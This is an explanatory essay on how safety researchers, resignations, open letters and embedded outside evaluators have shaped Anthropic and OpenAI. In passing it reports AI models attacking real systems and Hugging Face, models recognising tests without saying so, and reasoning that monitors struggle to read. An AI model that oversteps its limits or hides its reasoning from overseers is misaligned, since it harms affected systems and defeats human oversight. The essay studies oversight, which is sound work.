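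Interpretability could still have influenced some releases without delaying them. If Sonnet 4.5 had deleted the evidence in half the honeypots once researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, Anthropic could hardly have called it very likely "one of the most trustworthy systems yet released", and might have trained it further. Outsiders cannot tell how bad a result would have had to be to stop the launch. They could if the company published a limit before running the test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's decisions about its risk categories are still "a function of vibes", meaning an overall impression of many results. If so, even people inside the company might struggle to say how much one finding counted.

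The July paper describes a more direct route from interpretability to training. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say could also change how it reasons. The researchers therefore trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not directly trained it to behave better. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the Jacobian lens, and removing those representations largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that an interpretability finding can lead to a new training method. The method would count as a product change only if Anthropic used it on the models it sells.

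So far, the best-documented effects are on Anthropic's testing and investigations. The researchers who audited Sonnet 4.5 recommended that every frontier model undergo an internal audit before release, and that developers design more realistic tests. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team has put significant effort into finding out why Claude models attacked real systems during that summer's cybersecurity evaluations. Knowing the cause of an incident could help the company choose what to change in training, even if the first warning came from outside interpretability work.

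### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made the more ambitious prediction that within five to ten years interpretability would become a dependable "MRI for AI" that could diagnose problems in even very advanced models. The 2027 goal is hard to check because he did not list the problems or say what share of them would count as "most". It is also unclear whether he meant the beginning or the end of the year.

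Interpretability has made real progress since then. Anthropic has used these methods on several commercial models, and the methods have revealed planted flaws and cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. But finding some problems is much easier than reliably finding most of them. The incidents of summer 2026 are strong evidence that Anthropic could not yet do the latter, because it found three of them only in hindsight and has not said that any internal scan gave warning. In October 2026, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* still described interpretability as "very far from being solved", though it took Cammarata's claim seriously.

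*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that interpretability does not offer a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its author used to hold a view like Amodei's. A safeguard against deception has to work on models that conceal their aims, and an auditor who finds no deception may have missed it. This objection is weaker against using interpretability as one check among several.

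Anthropic has moved towards that more modest use. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had long focused on fully explaining how models work but now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had turned towards practical results more than a year earlier.

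The change is consistent with Anthropic still pursuing its 2027 goal, since detecting a problem doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. The need for such detection is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

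Anthropic is unlikely to have met the goal by the start of 2027, and meeting it by the end of that year would take faster progress than it has reported so far. The company could show it had met the goal by giving auditors some models with planted problems, some with problems that arose in ordinary training, and some with no known problems. It would then need to publish how many problems the auditors missed and how many false alarms they raised, with and without access to the models' internals.

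## What have resignations changed?

Interpretability researchers changed how Anthropic tests its models while working at the company. Other researchers left AI companies, often with a public warning, because they decided they could no longer do enough good there. Of the departures since 2024, only Daniel Kokotajlo's clearly led a company to change one of its rules. That rule governed what former OpenAI employees could say, and changing it did not affect how OpenAI built or tested its models. The other departures mostly attracted attention, and their effects are hard to separate from those of events around the same time.

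### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, when he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI expected departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and Kokotajlo refused to sign it.

Few people could afford to do the same, because OpenAI tied the agreement to shares that employees had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. Employees who signed kept those shares but received nothing more for their silence. According to documents obtained by the news site Vox, departing employees had 60 days to sign or lose the shares. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer.

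After one employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, telling him that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which people can sell their shares in a private company. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so someone excluded from every tender offer could own millions of dollars' worth and be unable to sell any. The company could have carried out this threat and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

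Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI equity because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company later. He said online that the equity was hard to value, but that it was probably about 85% of his family's net worth.

On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made the agreement public, describing its terms and naming Kokotajlo as someone who had refused them. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that week, and people were already asking why former staff said so little.

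Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. In April 2023 Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' shares, which gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel shares or block their sale. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had signed a letter stating the 60-day deadline. Altman's signatures show that he was responsible for the terms, but they don't prove that he was lying, because executives sometimes sign papers without reading every clause.

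Employees questioned Altman and other executives about the contract on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed it. CNBC, which saw the memo, reports that OpenAI also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism and said it would remove it from its standard exit papers. Under those terms, Kokotajlo had not lost his shares.

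The release did not cover people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes it as covering "a majority" of past employees. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics take part in tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

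Kokotajlo's refusal probably led to the new rule. The old provision had been in place since 2019, and OpenAI abandoned it six days after Piper's article. Kwon told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so OpenAI might eventually have changed its paperwork anyway. But the company was still pressing people to sign that spring, and new paperwork alone would not have released people who had already signed. Kokotajlo also had help from the people who leaked documents to Vox and from current employees who complained.

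Former employees could now say what they thought of OpenAI, but they still had to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined. In 2026 OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, according to the Wall Street Journal. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Morgan Dwyer, an OpenAI policy executive, said she did not know whether that was why they were fired.

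The freedom to criticise still had some value. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a judge to consider a brief accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission (Fortune, 2025). Under the old terms, anyone who had signed the exit agreement would have risked losing their shares by joining them.

### Miles Brundage and Steven Adler

The departure of Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, in October 2024 had less effect on the company's rules, and he did not present it as a protest. One of his reasons was that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's policies.

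Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint two months earlier. He told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate. The two similar accounts are some evidence of a real problem. But both people worked on policy and governance, where a company has an unusually strong motive to control what its staff publish, so their experience may not have been typical of technical researchers. OpenAI is not known to have relaxed its publication rules in response to either complaint.

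The most visible result of Brundage's departure was that OpenAI disbanded his team. Brundage did not urge his colleagues to follow him. In his farewell message he called working at OpenAI "an incredibly high impact opportunity" and told them they had an obligation to speak up when they thought the company could do better.

Safety researchers can remain useful after leaving a company. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, criticized it for dropping a promise about testing when it revised its Preparedness Framework. Anyone could have noticed the omission by comparing the old and new versions, but a former safety researcher was more likely to know that it mattered. Adler's criticism informed the public, but OpenAI is not known to have restored the promise.

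### The departures of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that he said his team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he was concerned about bioterrorism and other risks.

Anthropic's revised scaling policy, which no longer contained the pledge to pause, took effect 13 days after Semafor's report, so Sharma's resignation did not prevent the change. It is not known whether he was objecting to it, and the company had probably written most of the new policy before he left. The warning that Semafor quotes also does not mention any decision that Anthropic could have reversed, whereas Kokotajlo had objected to a particular clause, which OpenAI could delete within a week.

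Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI that month, objected to advertising. Advertising can harm users, for example by giving a company a reason to manipulate them, but we can infer little from her objection about whether OpenAI was neglecting catastrophic risks. News reports still tended to treat that month's departures as a single wave. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers responsible for safety guardrails leaving OpenAI and Anthropic within a week.

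### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention, although he was not a safety researcher. He had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from text and other data. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May because he thought it was more open about safety. The Hugging Face attack added to his worries. He raised them with his managers and considered a safety job, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

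Sources disagree about the day he announced his departure on X. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says Monday (7 September). AP and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, say Tuesday.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the danger but had talked themselves into racing because they expected every competitor to be less careful. But he told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He believed no company could responsibly build AI more capable than humans without government intervention or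 a coordinated slowdown.

Leike had complained that his team lacked computing power, which OpenAI's executives could have provided. Coxon objected to the competition between companies, so Anthropic could not have satisfied him by giving its safety researchers more resources. He was fairly hopeful about ending that competition. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives his thread at length in Turkish. In it, he argues that the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of AI development. He also urged researchers at AI companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

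#### Support from colleagues who stayed

Senior safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of the warning, which was new. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, the head of its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

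Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan is more informative, because he was in a good position to know and it could only embarrass a company preparing to go public. In the statements Nolan quotes, neither Hubinger nor Marks called Anthropic irresponsible, but Marks said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

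AP reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The figure probably refers to views, which X displays on each post. Many people will have been counted more than once, so the audience was probably smaller.

#### What followed in Congress and New York

Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress had called for action within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, an idea Lieu had also raised privately with Democratic leaders.

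The leaders who controlled Congress showed little interest. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility.

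New York's city council went further and invited Coxon to testify on 5 October. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, the council was considering a kill switch, outside checks on some AI systems before deployment in the city, and a right for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. Executives therefore had to answer questions about catastrophic risk in public. Dwyer said she did not know how likely a catastrophe was, but that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable.

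Coxon's resignation probably explains much of the timing of this activity and why he was the star witness, but it explains less of the content. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, and Coxon told the council that a kill switch might help in the short term but "some kind of slowdown" was necessary. The council was still debating its proposals when he testified.

The companies' own changes are even harder to attribute to Coxon. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training in July and August, before he resigned, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Later in September, OpenAI paused training again and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a new incident and its own test results gave it specific reasons for both decisions. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it was training a model significantly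 more powerful than Astra.

### Did half of OpenAI's safety researchers leave in 2024?

The common claim that about half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024 comes from Kokotajlo. He told Goldman in August of that year that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained. By his count, about 14 had left, or 47%. Others have since repeated the figure as "more than half", which would require at least 16 departures out of 30.

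Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike, and Collin Burns, the first author of the paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. With Kokotajlo, that makes 11 of the 14 departures he estimated, if he counted all of them, so his estimate is plausible. But it is one person's count, made four months after he left, of a group with no agreed membership. It covers researchers working on the long-term risks of AGI and leaves out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. The 200 safety staff Kolter counted in 2026 are a much broader group, so the two numbers don't show that the AGI safety group recovered.

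The figure also does not show why people left. Kokotajlo described them as "individually giving up" and suspected that many shared his fears, but he said he could not speak for all of them. Researchers also leave for better pay or more interesting work. Telling whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast would require comparing them with OpenAI's other researchers over the same months. If 45% of those researchers had also left, the cause would probably be company-wide, while a rate of 10% would suggest a problem specific to safety.

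OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate", but it did not address the number. Neither OpenAI nor its competitors are known to publish departure rates for safety staff, so a few prominent resignations at OpenAI are weak evidence that its safety researchers left at a higher rate than those at Google DeepMind or Meta. Google DeepMind has had departures too, including Alex Turner, who used to do alignment research there and testified at the New York hearing alongside Kokotajlo and Coxon.

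### The costs of leaving

A researcher who resigns loses access to unreleased models and to the meetings where executives decide what to do with them. This loss matters more when the researcher had more influence. Leike gave up an important title, but executives had already been refusing his team's requests for chips. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and did not work on safety, so he probably gave up little influence over its safety decisions. He also gave up his shares as Anthropic prepared for a stock market listing. That makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, although the value of the shares is not public.

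Hubinger and Marks supported a public warning without resigning. Employees can do this only if their employer tolerates it, and less senior employees may not want to test whether theirs does.

Some of the people who left OpenAI joined a competitor. Leike went to Anthropic, and so, in August 2024, did John Schulman, a cofounder who was leading OpenAI's alignment work. OpenAI had lost two alignment leaders in about three months. They could continue their research at Anthropic, so the field lost less than OpenAI did. But if cautious researchers gather at one company, the others have fewer people to notice a dangerous model or argue against releasing it, and a model from any of these companies could cause a catastrophe. Staff also move the other way, as Scandinaro did when he left Anthropic for OpenAI.

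The rapid turnover among OpenAI's heads of preparedness suggests that hiring a replacement does not necessarily restore what a company has lost. The people who remain may also be less inclined to object. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most employees think and on their incentives. Each sceptic who resigns increases the majority's share of the staff, and a public resignation may discourage other sceptics from applying.

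But a former employee can gain influence outside the company. Kokotajlo became executive director of the AI Futures Project and has continued to warn about AI. Before Coxon resigned, he met Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was the right decision. Kokotajlo thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but he told Goldman he wished he had left earlier.

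## What have employees achieved by speaking out together?

Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement on his own. On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI dropped the agreement's penalties, he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking all AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees signed another letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development. Companies and California have granted part of the first letter's requests. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the second letter at once, but the federal government is not known to have granted its request. The most concrete step since then, letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, came from a proposal by Amodei.

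### A right to warn

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could share this information, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers did not yet involve breaking any law.

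The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and no company may punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. Staff must have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Staff may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
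4. Companies must not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already met most of the first demand by releasing former staff from its ban on criticism. But the word "hindering" in that demand would also cover OpenAI's threat to exclude critics from share sales, which the company had not clearly renounced.

OpenAI had also begun to meet the second demand. The Decoder reported at the time that the company had an anonymous integrity hotline, and the company had announced its Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter. Altman was then a member of that committee, so an employee who complained to it about his decisions would have been complaining partly to him. Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy is narrower than the letter's demand, because a model can be dangerous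 without anyone having breached the policy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of the second demand into law. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of the most serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The danger need not involve a crime, which addresses the signatories' complaint about older laws. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. But the law does not protect staff who go to the press or an independent organisation, and it leaves out most engineers. Coxon, who worked on pre-training, would probably not have qualified. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to the law, which California passed fifteen months later.

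Progress on the other two demands is harder to find. Anthropic has tolerated some public criticism, including Hubinger's, but no company is known to have accepted the fourth demand. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had allegedly shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. The facts are disputed, so it is unclear whether accepting the fourth demand would have protected them. Even so, their dismissal may make other employees more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

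### A letter that chief executives could sign

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) differed in having company leaders among its signatories. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's Shengjia Zhao. Leike and Olah signed too. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and within days Willison counted 1,324. Anthropic employees took little risk by signing because their chief executive had signed too.

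The letter's signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause or specify the tools.

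The vague wording helped people with different views sign. In personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

The government could already restrict the release of individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. But the signatories were worried that a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one, which limits on release do not prevent.

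The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for such tools, including the ability to slow down. Meta declined to comment, although its chief AI scientist had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little with these endorsements, since the letter called for government action that would have bound their competitors too. The 2024 letter, by contrast, had asked companies to give up some of their power over their own staff.

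In a statement on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately agree on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), but his administration agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help in an emergency, but it would not let anyone control the speed of AI research.

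### Amodei's promise and Altman's reply

Amodei took up the letter's phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI agents from that year's weak models. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers had more capable models to study.

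He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its staff and unreleased models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter to these later steps because a company is unlikely to slow down if it cannot tell whether its competitors are slowing down too.

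He proposed that they check whether a company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well it aligned its models, including during training. Anthropic committed to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

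Both companies had already tried something similar on a small scale. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and published the results in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI escorted both on site and gave them devices that never left the building. It received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary and that the researchers could not disclose what it had removed. Ordinary employees do not need an escort, so a promise of employee-like access implied a large change.

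### What each company put in place

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

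METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier will investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

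OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
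| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Short pilot | Saved versions of the model, with records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents, and researchers who can explain them |
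| Goodfire at OpenAI | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training | Short pilot | The internal computations of models |

Apollo's team of six will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' aims, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

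The other three have different rights and aims. METR can choose what to investigate within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi compared its role to contract work.

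### Is this employee-level access?

Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on the assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

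Under Apollo's terms, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. Such an employee therefore cannot discuss worries about a manager's decision with Apollo in confidence. In 2024, *A Right to Warn* had asked for an anonymous route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An embedded evaluator could have provided that route, but OpenAI's rules prevent Apollo from doing so.

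All three dismissed researchers considered the terms a retreat from Altman's promise and said the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Since Altman had already promised employee-like access, Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" By his account, nobody had a good answer. The three had reason to resent OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

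OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and had a process for getting official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

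She may be right about technical material. OpenAI's list of resources for assessors includes source code and saved versions of models, and METR could learn a lot from one large training run. But Anthropic had announced its terms with METR a month earlier, so OpenAI had an example to follow even without an industry standard. OpenAI's programme also leaves out the first job on Amodei's list because, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, accusing it of breaking its own policies.

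Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic also chose its own evaluators, though it requires them to be independent, for example by not owning its shares or taking its money (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*).

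It is too early to credit the arrangement with new findings. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. In the second, on the risks of automating AI research, METR raised concern about how close companies were to AI that improves itself without human help. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so it might have written both without anyone working inside the company.

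### Why did the companies act?

The summer's incidents best explain the timing of the promises. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons and told every company to act as if it had happened to them. The trials at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in July show the companies were already interested in embedded evaluation, but their chief executives promised it on a larger scale only after a public failure.

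Staff probably influenced the promises, but the evidence is indirect. The July letter did not mention embedded evaluators, but it asked for tools to control the pace of development, and evaluators who can verify an agreement are one such tool. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. However, Amodei had also signed the letter, and he might have written the same essay even if his staff had said nothing. Coxon's resignation that week drew attention to the subject, which made it a good moment to publish.

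Employees can also pressure companies by choosing where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when new recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could help explain why Altman matched Amodei's promise so quickly, since both companies want the same researchers. But Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as a good influence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also worries that candidates may cite a practice just to show they would fit in.

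Commercial motives are also plausible. Outlook India reports in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. A reputation for caution could reassure investors, and outside evaluators cost much less than delaying a model. These motives explain why companies would like outside evaluation in general, but not why Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. Reuters had reported days before Anthropic announced its terms that both companies were seeking significant control over publication. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, and METR publicly called for timely publication and private staff interviews the day before the announcement. METR had also secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could afford to refuse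 bad terms.

The companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, 17 days after the original promises, so it cannot explain why they made them. It may explain why OpenAI carried out a weaker version, because an assessment of selected safety controls could satisfy the accord without giving anyone an employee's access. ITPro reports that OpenAI said in its November announcement that the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, where it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The announcement did not mention Altman's promise.

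The prospect of regulation gave both companies another reason to act early, since legislators often start from what an industry already does. OpenAI said it wanted to help establish industry best practices. In November Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development. If Congress adopted OpenAI's version of embedded evaluation, companies could still decide which employees an evaluator may meet. Evaluators would have much more freedom to find out what those employees know under a law based on METR's terms at Anthropic.

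## Would the companies have acted differently without safety researchers?

OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial and political reasons for giving outside evaluators access, besides any pressure from their staff. Companies have similar reasons to do most of what safety researchers ask for. A company that stops its chatbot insulting people keeps more customers, and one that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon avoids lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. A company that adopts a safeguard proposed by its safety staff might have adopted it a few months later without them.

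The answer also depends on how many safety researchers we imagine removing. If one had taken a different job, a colleague might have done the same work. If a company had employed none, its engineers and lawyers would have taken over part of the job, probably starting with the faults that customers notice. If nobody had worked on AI safety, the companies would also lack the methods they now copy from one another. Individual researchers may therefore be easy to replace even if their field has greatly changed the industry.

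Safety staff should make the most difference where a safeguard is expensive and mainly protects people who aren't customers. A rude chatbot embarrasses its maker within days, as Microsoft discovered with Bing. But suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic. In most years, ignoring that risk would cost the company nothing, so somebody has to argue for spending money to reduce it.

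### From backflips to ChatGPT

RLHF is the best case for testing these ideas, because its inventors wrote down why they wanted it and it later made a lot of money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table well, and a robot trained on a crude formula may score highly while doing something useless. The paper links this problem to the worry that AI systems could pursue goals that differ from ours. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI, including Amodei, and three at DeepMind, including Leike.

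Their method replaces the formula with human judgement. A person watches two video clips of the AI system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score:

probability that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

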